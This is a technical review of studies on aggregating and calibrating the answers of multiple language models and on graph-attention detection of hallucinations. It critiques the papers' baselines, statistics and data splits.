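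*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) calls replacing a wrong answer with a right one a rescue, and the reverse a regression. In these terms, the GAT would need about seven rescues and one regression on HellaSwag. The paper recommends reporting both counts alongside accuracy. For Kallem's methods, they would show whether the lead over boosted trees is more than chance.

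### Three answers make very few graphs

Kallem attributes the GAT's lead to attention finding small, coherent groups of correct answers among a larger number of scattered wrong ones. Kallem says this happens mainly on questions where the models disagree, such as hard ARC-Challenge questions, and that boosted trees do nearly as well when the models agree. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the two kinds of question.

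The explanation does not fit a panel of three models. Ignoring which model gave which answer, a graph of three answers can have only four shapes: no edges, one edge, two edges that meet at one answer, or all three edges. Any group of two answers is a majority, so the only possible minority is a single answer. If that answer has no edges, it receives no messages from the others, and its score depends on its own features, which the boosted trees also get.

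Two of Kallem's three worked examples need at least five models, so they cannot occur in this experiment, which uses three. In one, several models choose implausible continuations of a HellaSwag story, while "a smaller cluster of answers from two models" is right. In the other, most models repeat a myth about vaccine side effects, and two give a cautious, correct answer.

In the remaining example, which does have three models, Llama and Qwen reason almost identically about a GSM8K problem but reach different numbers because one of them makes an arithmetic error. Mistral reaches the correct number in another way, and the GAT selects its answer. But if only one of Llama and Qwen made an error, the other presumably agreed with Mistral, so a majority vote would also have selected the correct number.

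Message passing could still help more modestly. Suppose Llama and Mistral agree on a mathematics problem and Qwen disagrees. Boosted trees score Llama's answer using the size of its cluster, but not which model agreed with it. A GAT can pass Mistral's identity and other features to Llama's node, which would help if agreement with Mistral is weaker evidence than agreement with Qwen. The network could then lower the scores of both agreeing answers enough for Qwen's answer to be selected.

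With a fixed panel, though, a per-answer classifier could get the same information directly. Each answer has only two possible partners, so the designer could append their features to the answer's own in a fixed order. Bhattacharjya and colleagues ordered their random forest's similarity inputs in much the same way. If boosted trees with these extra features matched the GAT, the graph network would have no remaining advantage.

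It is also unclear how often Kallem's graphs have any missing edges. Kallem computes similarities by joining the embeddings from two models, Sentence-BERT and E5-base-v2, end to end. According to DeepInfra, a company that hosts AI models, cosine similarities from E5-base-v2 tend to fall between about 0.7 and 1.0. Hugging Face's *e5 small v2*, the documentation for a smaller model in the E5 family, gives the same range for that model. If both embeddings have length 1 as vectors, the similarity of the joined embeddings is the average of the two models' similarities. Two answers with an E5 similarity of 0.8 therefore need a Sentence-BERT similarity of only 0.6 to reach the threshold of 0.7.

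Answers to the same question share much of their vocabulary, so most graphs may have all three edges. A standard GAT ignores edge weights, so it would treat the answers in such a graph as an unordered set. Its lead would then show at most that the features of the other two answers help to score each answer.

A larger panel allows for correct minorities, but finding them does not require a graph. Rozza and colleagues estimated the reliability of each of their nine models without labels. Their method starts with a guess at the right answers, estimates each model's reliability from that guess, uses the estimates to improve the guess, and repeats. It then gives more weight to the more reliable models, using eight sampled answers from each model.

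On questions where at least one model was right but the correct answer was not the single most common one, this method chose correctly 55.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for a majority vote. The same rule with weights based on labelled answers reached 53.5%. Both chose correctly on about 96% of the questions where the single most common answer was correct.

### Calibration and misconceptions

Kallem reports that the GAT's Brier score was roughly 10% lower than the best single model's. Among answers with a stated probability between 0.8 and 0.9, about 78% were correct for the GAT and about 65% for the single model. Part of the Brier score improvement may come from the GAT choosing correct answers more often. If each method always stated its own average accuracy as its probability, the scores would be 0.239 for the GAT and 0.247 for the single model, a difference of 3%.

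The paper gives no calibration results for boosted trees or logistic regression, and none for the single model after Platt scaling or isotonic regression. The improvement could therefore come from training on labels, as it could for Li and colleagues' network.

The TruthfulQA results also lack figures for the other trained judges. On questions that offered both a plausible falsehood and a non-committal option such as "I don't know", majority vote chose the falsehood 36.4% of the time, the best single model 33.7% and the GAT 26.1%. Kallem found that the GAT often favoured answers that admit uncertainty when the models were split. This behaviour is useful, but without the missing figures we cannot credit it to the graph.

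### Doubts about the data

The single models did much worse than in other tests. Kallem's best model on GSM8K got 62.5% right, while the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives 85.7% for Qwen2-7B and 79.6% for Llama-3-8B. Random sampling can explain part of this gap. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) reports 72.8% for Qwen2-7B when it always picks the most likely token and 60.8% when it samples. But Kallem used a low temperature of 0.2, so the result should be closer to 72.8%. On ARC-Challenge, a randomly chosen model got 32.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

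Kallem counts responses that ran out of tokens or lacked a readable final line as wrong, which may explain some of the missing accuracy. A trained judge could learn to avoid these responses based on their length and wording, so part of its gain over the single models may come from spotting malformed answers. A simple rule could do the same by switching to another model whenever the first gives no readable answer.

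Kallem describes drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, but the paper that introduced the benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (2021), lists only 817. Either some questions appear more than once, possibly in both the training and test sets, or the sample was smaller than stated.

GSM8K has enough questions, but the ranking model's accuracy of 67.4% on it does not fit the description either. Three runs on 200 questions give 600 answers in total, and the nearest possible scores are 404 correct (67.3%) and 405 correct (67.5%). The paper may have used a different test set or a different average from the one it describes. This matters because the trained judges differ by only one or two points.

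### Cost and upkeep

Kallem acknowledges that asking three models triples the computation needed for an answer. Having Mistral grade the reasoning adds more. A fair comparison would use the same amount of computation on the best model alone, for example by taking a vote over several of its answers. Kallem does test a vote over five answers, but they always come from Llama, even on benchmarks where another model may be better.

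Ma and Zhang made this kind of comparison with three newer reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions. They started from one model's majority vote over 16 answers and replaced it when enough of a second model's eight answers agreed on a different answer. This sometimes improved on the weaker model but never clearly beat the stronger model alone, even when the stronger model voted with only eight answers. Their rule for combining answers was much simpler than a trained judge, so the result does not rule out a gain from Kallem's method.

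The judge also needs labelled questions, and Kallem warns that it may do worse on tasks where the models' patterns of agreement differ from those in training. It has to be retrained or adapted whenever a model in the panel is updated or replaced, and it may amplify biases that all the models share. There appears to be no revised version of the paper, and no reply or replication.

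## Agents that have talked to each other: separating agreement from influence

In Kallem's panel, no model saw another's answer. In many other systems, language models exchange answers before settling on a final one. If nine models adopt a tenth's answer, their agreement adds no evidence that it is correct. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, which Huang, Li and colleagues released in May 2026, describes CAGE-CAL, a graph network that tries to account for this. Each node in its graphs is an agent, a language model with its own instructions. For each question, CAGE-CAL estimates the probability that the panel's most common answer is correct.

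### When vote shares are too low or too high

Huang and colleagues built a panel of 20 agents by giving each of four small open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4) five different prompts. One prompt asks for a direct answer, and the others ask for some form of reasoning, such as making a plan or recalling similar problems. They tested the panel under five communication patterns on questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with up to ten options) and BIG-Bench Hard (23 kinds of difficult reasoning task). The last column gives the ECE of the vote share, averaged over the benchmarks.

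| Pattern | What the agents see before their final answer | ECE of the vote share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nothing | 0.180 |
| Debate | Everyone sees all the first answers and then answers again | 0.146 |
| Chain | Each agent sees the answers of all agents before it | 0.195 |
| Hub and spokes | One agent sees the other 19 answers, and the rest see nothing | 0.176 |
| Tree (15 agents) | Seven agents each see the answers of two others, and eight see nothing | 0.148 |

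Vote shares underestimate the chance that the most common answer is right when the wrong agents disagree with each other. If 11 of 20 agents give the same answer and no other answer gets more than one vote, its vote share is still only 0.55. Vote shares were too low in this way on GSM8K, where the independent panel got 94.7% of the test questions right but the accuracy estimated from its vote shares was much lower.

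Vote shares overestimate reliability when communication draws agents to the same wrong answer. The clearest case was the chain on TruthfulQA, where the most common answer was right only 20.7% of the time. The independent panel did no better, at 20.0%, so the agents were already inclined towards the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests, and the chain probably just added votes to them.

Communication can make the vote share better calibrated. Debate and the tree both had a lower ECE than independent answering, perhaps because convergence raises vote shares on benchmarks where they were too low.

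To find out why agents fail together, Huang and colleagues measured how correlated correctness was within 4,325 pairs of agents. Independent agents with different models and prompts had an average correlation of 0.35. Sharing a model added 0.10 and sharing a prompt only 0.01, so varying the prompts did little to diversify the errors. Among the communication structures, the chain added 0.18, debate 0.12, the tree 0.07 and the hub 0.01. The paper attributes 0.00% of the explained variance to sharing a model, which is inconsistent with its other rows. Judging by those, a coefficient of 0.10 should explain roughly 5%.

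A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent voters. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, apply it to panels of three, and for $n$ agents with an average correlation of $\rho$ it is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

For Huang and colleagues' 20 agents, this gives about 2.4 voters when they answer independently and 1.7 in a chain. Most of the loss therefore occurs without any communication, because some questions are easy or hard for every agent and the models share some mistakes.

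### Influence or a second attempt

An agent that changes its answer after reading others' answers might have changed it anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), Hao, Wu and colleagues asked five copies of GPT-4o to reconsider their answers to MMLU-Pro questions on which the copies had disagreed. The agents changed their answers in 37% of cases without seeing any other agent's answer.

For 29.3% of the answers that remained after this test, the agent switched to another agent's answer when it saw what the others had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Because influence can correct mistakes as well as introduce them, a calibration method has to learn when it helps.

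Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, found an even larger effect of reconsideration. Seven models judged whether computer programs were correct, and after one round of debate the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. In a matched comparison, asking the models to reconsider without showing them the others' verdicts produced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity.

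In Shu's results, 16 of the panel's 24 wrong decisions had at least one dissenter before the debate. After three rounds, all 22 remaining wrong decisions were unanimous, so the vote share no longer helped identify them.

Batra and colleagues isolated influence by comparing agents that debated with agents that reconsidered their answers equally often on their own. They tested three open models, each in panels of three copies. Debate increased the share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points over the control, and improved accuracy over the initial vote by about one point at most. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control.

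Huang and colleagues did not run such a control, but their hub pattern comes close, because 19 of its 20 agents answered alone. On TruthfulQA, 23.1% of the agents that had been right in the independent run were wrong in the hub run, compared with 31.7% in the chain. Random variation between runs could therefore explain nearly three quarters of the chain's apparent harm. On GSM8K, communication seems to have helped without doing extra harm, since the chain corrected 54.5% of wrong answers and the hub only 24.9%, while both turned about 6% of right answers into wrong ones.

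Asking the agents how confident they are does not solve the problem. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that stated confidence rose by 10.5 points during discussions that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 5.5 points in those that ended in a right one. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that debate narrowed the gap in stated confidence between right and wrong answers. In the most extreme case it reports, Ministral agents stated an average confidence of 98.1% on difficult arithmetic problems but got 14.4% right.

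### Two graphs of the same panel

CAGE-CAL builds one graph of the panel after communication and another of the same agents answering the same question independently. Both graphs have one node per agent. (A later method, *UMAS* (2026), instead gives each agent a separate node for every round of communication.)

Each node has 23 numbers. One is the agent's confidence, computed from the probabilities of its tokens. Others record whether the agent supports the most common answer, how its answer ranks by votes, and the size of the panel. Three summarise how strongly the agent's correctness correlates with that of the other agents. The remaining 16 are a compressed embedding of the agent's answer.

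An edge between two agents carries two numbers. The first is 1 if one agent could see the other's answer and 0 if not, and in the independent graph it is always 0. The second is the correlation between the two agents' correctness on the 20 training questions most similar to the current one. Suppose both agents were right on 12 of these questions, both were wrong on 4, and each was the only one right on 2. Each agent's accuracy is then 0.7, and the correlation is

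$$\frac{0.6 - 0.7 \times 0.7}{0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.52.$$

These edges record dependence between agents, not the similarity of their answers. Two agents can be highly correlated even if they always give different wrong answers. CAGE-CAL uses answer similarity in the node features and in one of its group edges.

A group edge, or hyperedge, can join any number of nodes. CAGE-CAL uses group edges to join agents that share a model, a prompt or an answer. In the graph of the communicating panel, a group edge also joins agents linked by the communication pattern.

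In each layer, an agent receives one message through its ordinary edges and one through its groups:

$$u_i = \varphi\Bigl(\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\,\Theta_1 h_j\Bigr), \qquad g_i = \varphi\Bigl(\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{e \ni i}\frac{1}{|e|}\sum_{j \in e}\Theta_2 h_j\Bigr).$$

The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ depends on the features of both agents, as in a standard GAT, and also on the two numbers on the edge. The group message averages over the $|e|$ members of each group $e$ and then over the agent's $m_i$ groups, without attention. The layer concatenates $u_i$ and $g_i$ to form the agent's new list.

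The network then pools all the agents' lists into one summary per graph, $s^{T}$ for the communicating panel and $s^{0}$ for the independent one. A small classifier turns the list $[\,s^{T},\ s^{0},\ s^{T}-s^{0},\ b\,]$ into a probability, where $b$ identifies the benchmark the question comes from. The difference $s^{T}-s^{0}$ is supposed to capture the effect of communication. It adds no information, since the classifier already has both summaries, but it may make learning easier. In a debate, the difference mixes influence with the effect of answering a second time.

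Training minimises the cross-entropy loss plus 0.4 times the Brier score. The cross-entropy term uses softened labels, 0.95 for a correct panel answer and 0.05 for an incorrect one, which discourages extreme probabilities. If panels are right 95% of the time, a prediction of 0.905 minimises this term on its own. The Brier term moves the prediction back towards 0.95. After training, a calibration step corrects the scale separately for each benchmark.

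### Results on five benchmarks

Huang and colleagues used 500 questions from each benchmark, with 300 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. They ran every question three times under each communication pattern. The table gives averages over benchmarks and patterns.

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.728 | 0.180 | 0.190 |
| Vote share with Platt scaling | 0.728 | 0.082 | 0.148 |
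| GraphCal, a GCN over the agents | 0.703 | 0.195 | 0.193 |
| Boosted trees on summary numbers | 0.712 | 0.106 | 0.156 |
| DiscoUQ-LLM, logistic regression on disagreement features | 0.735 | 0.071 | 0.144 |
| CAGE-CAL | 0.836 | 0.056 | 0.112 |

CAGE-CAL's main advantage is in ranking. Its ECE is only slightly better than the 0.070 for vote share with scaling-binning, which fits a curve and then replaces each value with the average of its bin.

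The lead in AUROC varies widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | DiscoUQ-LLM | CAGE-CAL | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.832 | 0.840 | 0.009 |
| TriviaQA | 0.822 | 0.861 | 0.039 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.719 | 0.797 | 0.077 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.641 | 0.777 | 0.137 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.659 | 0.905 | 0.246 |

On TriviaQA, an untrained language model that read the panel's answers and estimated the probability directly did slightly better than CAGE-CAL, with 0.863.

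As with Kallem's results, the error bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test questions, and each benchmark has only 100. The panel gets only about five of the GSM8K questions wrong, so every method's AUROC there is too imprecise for a lead of 0.009 to be meaningful. The gap on BIG-Bench Hard is far too large to be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues also tested on each communication pattern after training on the others. CAGE-CAL's average AUROC fell only from 0.836 to 0.822, and its ECE rose from 0.056 to 0.066. DiscoUQ-LLM's AUROC fell by a similar amount, from 0.735 to 0.723, but its ECE more than doubled, to 0.158. This would make sense if the same vote share corresponds to different accuracies under different patterns. In the same test, boosted trees had an ECE of 0.149 and GraphCal 0.200.

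The left-out patterns may not have been entirely new to CAGE-CAL. Its edges contain correlations estimated from labelled training questions answered under the same pattern. Huang and colleagues do not explain where these correlations came from when the pattern was missing from the training data. If they still used labelled runs of the left-out pattern, only the network's weights were learned without it, and anyone adopting a new pattern would need labelled answers for it.

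### What the graph contributed

The ablation adds the parts of CAGE-CAL one at a time:

| Version | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on summary numbers | 0.741 | 0.080 |
| Boosted trees on summary numbers | 0.748 | 0.080 |
| Graph of the communicating panel only | 0.813 | 0.070 |
| With the independent graph added | 0.819 | 0.068 |
| With group edges added | 0.826 | 0.068 |
| With the final loss added (full CAGE-CAL) | 0.836 | 0.056 |

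The independent graph, after which the method is named, adds only 0.006 to the AUROC. When the agents never communicate, the two graphs are the same, so comparing them gives no information. In the test with left-out patterns, however, CAGE-CAL had its highest AUROC, 0.842, on independent panels. Its lead over DiscoUQ-LLM there was 0.093, almost as large as its average lead of 0.099. Most of its ranking advantage therefore does not come from detecting influence.

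The largest gain, 0.065, comes from replacing boosted trees with a graph network over the communicating panel. But this step also changes the inputs. The graph network receives separate features for every agent, including an embedding of each answer, while the trees receive only numbers that summarise the panel, so the ablation does not show how much of the gain comes from passing messages along the edges.

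The correlations also give the network information from the labels of similar questions. CAGE-CAL sets a correlation to zero if either agent's correctness hardly varies across the 20 nearest training questions. If nearly all the correlations are zero, the agents were probably right on almost all of these questions or wrong on almost all of them. The network could learn to use this as a measure of difficulty, which is useful whether or not the agents influence one another.

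This could explain the result on BIG-Bench Hard. Its 300 training questions cover 23 kinds of task, about 13 each, so a question's nearest neighbours probably include many of the same kind. The answer embeddings may also reveal the task, since some tasks require a yes or no and others don't. If the panel is much better at some tasks than at others, recognising the task is enough to rank the answers fairly well. On GSM8K, which has only one kind of task, CAGE-CAL's lead almost disappears.

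The benchmark label cannot have the same effect, because Huang and colleagues compute the AUROC within each benchmark, where every question has the same label. The label can only help the network use the other features differently on different benchmarks.

A correlation from 20 questions is a very noisy measure of dependence between two specific agents. If the true correlation is zero, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.23. CAGE-CAL keeps an edge whenever the absolute correlation exceeds 0.05, which would happen by chance for about four in five unrelated pairs. Many of its graphs are therefore probably close to complete, and the network must rely on attention to down-weight the meaningless edges.

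Two further tests would help show what the graph adds. One would give a network the same 23 features per agent but no edges. The other would give boosted trees the panel's accuracy on the 20 nearest training questions. Mbacke and colleagues' simple classifiers already use a model's record on similar questions. Both tests could reuse Huang and colleagues' stored answers.

### Were the comparisons matched?

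The adapted DiscoUQ-LLM may lack the features that made the original effective. In *DiscoUQ*, Jiang (2026) designed the method for five agents that never communicate. When they disagree, a language model reads their reasoning and scores it on features such as how strong the minority's argument is, whether both sides cite the same evidence and how confident the majority sounds. A logistic regression combines these scores with the vote share. Huang and colleagues say only that their version uses "a small set of panel-level disagreement summaries" and don't mention a language model reading the reasoning.

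In Jiang's tests on 2,750 questions, the method raised the average AUROC from 0.770 for the vote count to 0.802. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it improved on vote share by only 0.007. The change of questions alone is unlikely to explain the smaller gain, because Jiang's features transferred well between subjects, with an average AUROC of 0.802 on benchmarks left out of training. Communication may also weaken the method, because the method scores the reasoning only when the agents disagree and uses default values when they are unanimous.

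GraphCal is an even less reliable substitute for the system it adapts. Li and colleagues connect answers by their cosine similarity. GraphCal instead removes the correlations, the group edges and the independent graph, and runs a GCN on the graph of communicating agents. Huang and colleagues do not specify which edges remain. If only the communication edges remain, an independent panel has no edges, and a debate has a complete graph with equal weights, on which one GCN layer makes all the agents' lists identical.

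GraphCal's calibration error is also suspiciously high. The paper states that all the trained baselines received the same post-hoc calibration as CAGE-CAL. This kind of correction cut the ECE of vote share from 0.180 to between 0.070 and 0.082, yet GraphCal's ECE was 0.195, worse than that of uncorrected vote share. Either the correction was not applied or something else went wrong, so the result is not good evidence against networks that use answer similarity.

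Boosted trees on summary numbers score 0.712 in the main comparison but 0.748 in the ablation, and the paper does not explain the difference. With the higher score, they would rank second, ahead of DiscoUQ-LLM.

The competing methods may also have had less training data. CAGE-CAL trains on 300 questions, but one part of the appendix describes the competing methods as training on the validation questions, which number 100 per benchmark. CAGE-CAL also averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks, which usually improves both ranking and calibration. The paper does not mention averaging for the competing methods.

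Despite these problems, CAGE-CAL's lead of 0.088 over the better of the two boosted-tree results is substantial. CAGE-CAL clearly uses information that vote shares and summary numbers don't contain, but the comparisons don't show that a graph network is needed to use it.

### Choosing a communication pattern by confidence

Because CAGE-CAL gives every pattern's answer a probability on the same scale, it can also choose between patterns. CAGE-SELECT runs the panel under all five patterns and returns the answer with the highest estimated probability. It got 67.2% of the test questions right on average, compared with 65.2% for using the best single pattern on each benchmark. Picking the pattern with the highest vote share, which needs no training, got 65.0%. Choosing a correct answer whenever at least one of the five patterns produced one would have got 73.4%.

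More than half of the gain comes from BIG-Bench Hard, where accuracy rose from 76.0% to 81.8%. Accuracy did not improve on GSM8K and rose by only 0.3 points on TruthfulQA. Huang and colleagues use GSM8K and TruthfulQA to illustrate vote shares that are too low and too high.

The selection also takes a lot of computation. Running all five patterns requires 115 language-model answers per question, or 95 if the debate reuses the independent answers as its first round. Debate alone requires 40 and got 65.0% right. Huang and colleagues do not test whether using the extra computation for more agents or samples within one pattern would have worked as well. Doubling the independent panel from 10 to 20 agents raised its accuracy from 60.3% to 64.3%, a larger gain than CAGE-SELECT's, though doubling it again would probably add less.

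## One graph over answers to many questions: graph attention for detecting hallucinations

The systems described so far build a separate graph for each question. In *Leveraging Graph Structures to Detect Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Nonkes, Agaronian and colleagues (2024) instead put 22,000 statements about 2,000 questions into a single graph and train a GAT to find hallucinations, meaning fluent but false statements. They presented the system at a workshop in August 2024, three months before Li and colleagues released their preprint.

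Nonkes and colleagues hypothesize that false statements resemble each other even when they concern different questions. Network researchers call the tendency of similar nodes to connect "homophily". If false statements show homophily, a statement whose neighbours are mostly false is probably false too, whatever its subject.

The network receives each statement without its question, which is a problem when the statement's correctness depends on the question. "A hormone that lowers blood sugar" correctly describes insulin but not adrenaline. Nonkes and colleagues left out TruthfulQA because its answers can only be judged together with their questions. In their own data, they kept only questions whose answers have at least five words, which excludes answers like "Yes" but not the hormone example.

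### Building a graph of 22,000 statements

The biomedical questions come from MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset. Each has 11 statements, one of which is the dataset's own answer. Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, wrote the other ten, five from a prompt with only the question and five from a prompt that added a supporting passage. Both prompts asked for a multiple-choice exam item with one accurate statement and four misleading ones, so each question has three true statements and eight false ones.

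BERT, an older language model, turns each statement into an embedding of 768 numbers. An edge connects two statements if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.85, a threshold that Nonkes and colleagues chose by trial. About 26 million of the 242 million possible pairs exceed it, so the average statement has about 2,400 neighbours. At most ten of these neighbours can come from the same question, so nearly all the messages a statement receives come from other questions.

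A small network first reduces each embedding to 32 numbers. A single GAT layer with two heads then produces three outputs per statement. The layer also takes the cosine similarity of each edge as input, which a standard GAT does not use.

The three outputs encode four ordered labels:

| Statement | Label | Target outputs |
|---|---|---|
| False, written by Llama 2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| True, written without the passage | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
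| True, written with the passage | 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| True, taken from the dataset | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

With this encoding, the model gets all three outputs wrong if it mistakes a dataset answer for a false statement, but only one wrong if it mistakes the answer for a true statement written with the passage.

### Contrastive embeddings and masked edges

BERT's training rewards it for capturing wording and context, not truth. Nonkes and colleagues therefore retrained the embeddings with contrastive learning, which pulls statements with the same label together and pushes the others apart. In its standard supervised form, the loss for statement $i$ is

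$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p \in P_i} \ln \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p / t)}{\sum_{a \neq i}\exp(z_i \cdot z_a / t)}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the new embedding, scaled to length 1, $P_i$ contains the other statements in the training batch with the same label, and $t$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose $t$ is 0.1 and the batch contains one statement with the same label and two with other labels. If the similarity is 0.9 to the first and 0.5 to each of the other two, the loss is 0.04. If these values are swapped, the loss is 4.70.

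Nonkes and colleagues kept the held-out statements separate during training by cutting every edge between them and the training statements. For validation they restored the edges between validation and training statements, and for the final test they used the whole graph. In this last step, which they call label recovery, new statements join the existing graph and one pass through the trained network gives their labels.

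A neighbouring statement's embedding can indirectly reveal its label, even though the network never receives that label as input. This is because contrastive training has already used the labels of the training statements to move their embeddings.

### Results on the biomedical statements

Recall is the share of a class that a model finds, and precision is the share of its predictions for that class that are right. Nonkes and colleagues average both over the four classes, giving each class equal weight. They also report AUC-PR, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold for predicting a class changes. The per-answer networks in the table are small ordinary neural networks.

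| Model | Recall, training | Recall, validation | Recall, test | AUC-PR, validation | AUC-PR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, contrastive embeddings | 0.824 | 0.531 | 0.514 | 0.421 | 0.406 |
| GAT, original BERT embeddings | 0.507 | 0.497 | 0.483 | 0.410 | 0.389 |
| Per-answer network, contrastive embeddings | 0.429 | 0.359 | 0.373 | 0.328 | 0.342 |
| DeBERTa, reading question and answer | 0.388 | 0.321 | – | 0.336 | – |
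| Per-answer network, question and answer | 0.321 | 0.315 | – | 0.295 | – |
| Vote of the five nearest neighbours, contrastive embeddings | – | 0.243 | – | 0.249 | – |
| Per-answer network, original BERT embeddings | 0.251 | 0.226 | – | 0.206 | – |

The GAT's lead of 0.14 in test recall over the per-answer network is too large to be chance. Even with only about 300 test statements in each true class, the standard error of the average recall is roughly 0.013. The contribution of contrastive training is less certain. It raised the GAT's recall by 0.32 on the training statements but by only 0.03 on the test statements, so most of the gain did not carry over to new statements.

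The baselines look poorly trained. Contrastive learning had already used the labels to separate the embeddings of the training statements. The GAT reached a recall of 0.824 on these statements, but the per-answer network reached only 0.429 with the same kind of embeddings. It should have done better even without neighbours, because each statement's label had helped shape its embedding. DeBERTa's 0.388 is also low for a model that could probably memorise 15,400 training statements. Both baselines may have learned to answer "false" too often, since 73% of the statements are false.

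With the original BERT embeddings, the GAT's validation recall was 0.27 higher than the per-answer network's. Contrastive embeddings helped the per-answer network more, reducing the gap to 0.17. A better-trained baseline might narrow it further.

The nearest-neighbour vote is the paper's most direct test of homophily, and it failed. It did about as well as calling every statement false, with a recall of 0.24 (against 0.25) and a precision of 0.19 (against 0.18). Nonkes and colleagues conclude that attention is needed to identify the important neighbours. The result also counts against their premise, because a vote should work if statements lie near others with the same truth value. A statement's closest neighbours probably share its topic instead, and for a true statement, eight of the ten others on the same question are false.

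### Truth or authorship

Three of the four labels apply to true statements and differ only in who wrote them and with what help. A model can therefore raise its average recall by recognising who wrote a statement. A classifier that could only tell MS MARCO's answers from Llama's writing, and labelled everything by Llama false, would find all the false statements and all the dataset answers but none of Llama's true statements. Its average recall would be 0.50 and its average precision 0.45, counting zero for the two labels it never uses.

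The GAT's test recall of 0.514 is barely higher than that, but its precision of 0.543 is clearly better. The paper reports neither recall for each class nor a result for true against false, so how well the GAT detects falsehood on these data is unknown. Merging the three true labels and rescoring the existing predictions would show this without retraining.

### Splitting by statement or by question

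Nonkes and colleagues split the statements at random, with 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing. On average, seven of a test statement's ten companions are in the training set, and almost every test statement has at least one there. If the training set contains "BRCA1 makes a protein that repairs DNA", labelled true, a network that labels "The BRCA1 gene produces a DNA-repair protein" as true may only be matching a paraphrase. Cutting the edges during training does not prevent this, because the trained weights and the contrastive embeddings still reflect what the network learned from the companions.

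Splitting by question removes this shortcut because it keeps all the statements about one question on the same side of the split. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) compared splitting by question with splitting by answer for detectors that read a language model's internal activations. With ten answers per question, splitting by answer raised the AUROC of every detector they tested, by less than one point in some cases and more than 13 in others. The largest increase was for a detector called HARP, which rose from 67.7% to 81.0% on questions from Natural Questions.

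Part of that inflation cannot occur in the biomedical data, because every question has exactly eight false statements. Recognising the question alone therefore doesn't help a detector predict which statements are false, and a shortcut would have to come from similar content. Some of Sharma and colleagues' questions are much harder than others, so a detector that recognises a hard question can guess that its answers are wrong. They therefore also report an AUROC that compares answers only within the same question.

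Overlap does not always matter much. In one matched comparison in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), allowing the same person on both sides of the split raised the AUROC only from 0.908 to 0.917 on *ScientistQA*, which has several questions about each person. The per-answer network also had access to companions during training, so overlap explains the GAT's lead only if the GAT benefits more from it. This is plausible because the GAT can also receive messages from the companions at test time.

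### Falsehoods written on request

Llama 2 was prompted to write the false statements, which may have left traces in their wording. Each prompt called for an accurate statement followed by four misleading ones. The misleading statements had to be plausible but also "not easily mistaken for accurate information", which could have produced blatant errors. However, Llama 2 wrote the true and false statements in the same reply, so they share more of their style than texts from separate prompts would.

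A classifier can also do well on other datasets using surface cues alone. HaluBench tests whether a model can spot answers that the source text does not support. According to *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), a classifier that used only weighted word counts from the answer, without the source text, reached an AUROC of 0.842 on the unfiltered version.

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) tests whether falsehoods written on request are easier to detect than a person's wrong answers. A non-expert answered 212 questions from memory, making up what they did not know. The paper measures how often the question's embedding was closer to the correct answer than to the false one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was 69% to 78% for the person's made-up answers, depending on the embedding model, and 88% to 97% for HaluEval, a dataset of falsehoods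 that ChatGPT wrote on request.

Marín attributes the difference to traces of the instruction, but another result in the paper weakens that explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote false answers to the 212 questions on request, and the rate for those was 73% to 76%, about the same as for the human ones. Requested falsehoods are therefore not always easy to detect. The model, the prompt and the choice of questions probably matter too.

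Detectors trained on artificial errors can also catch real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes detectors trained only on errors that a language model had inserted into peer reviews of scientific papers. One of them found all 20 genuine hallucinations in 1,161 real reviews, although its false-positive rate was 22.1%. The detectors' performance also stayed largely stable on errors inserted by two other language models.

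### Results on outside data

Nonkes and colleagues rebuilt the graph for two existing datasets and retrained the network on each, so these tests show whether the method works on other datasets but not whether a network trained on biomedical falsehoods recognises other kinds. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) distinguish benchmarks with natural, deliberately elicited and synthetic errors, and warn against comparing scores across benchmarks built in different ways.

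The SelfCheckGPT dataset is the closer of the two to ordinary use, because GPT-3 was not asked to make errors. It wrote short biographies, and people marked 1,908 sentences in them as accurate or as containing minor or major inaccuracies. The competing method draws more samples from the model and compares each sentence with them using BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings.

| Method | AUC-PR, inaccurate sentences | AUC-PR, accurate sentences |
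|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.730 | 0.270 |
| GAT, contrastive embeddings | 0.780 | 0.400 |
| Sampling with BERTScore | 0.820 | 0.442 |

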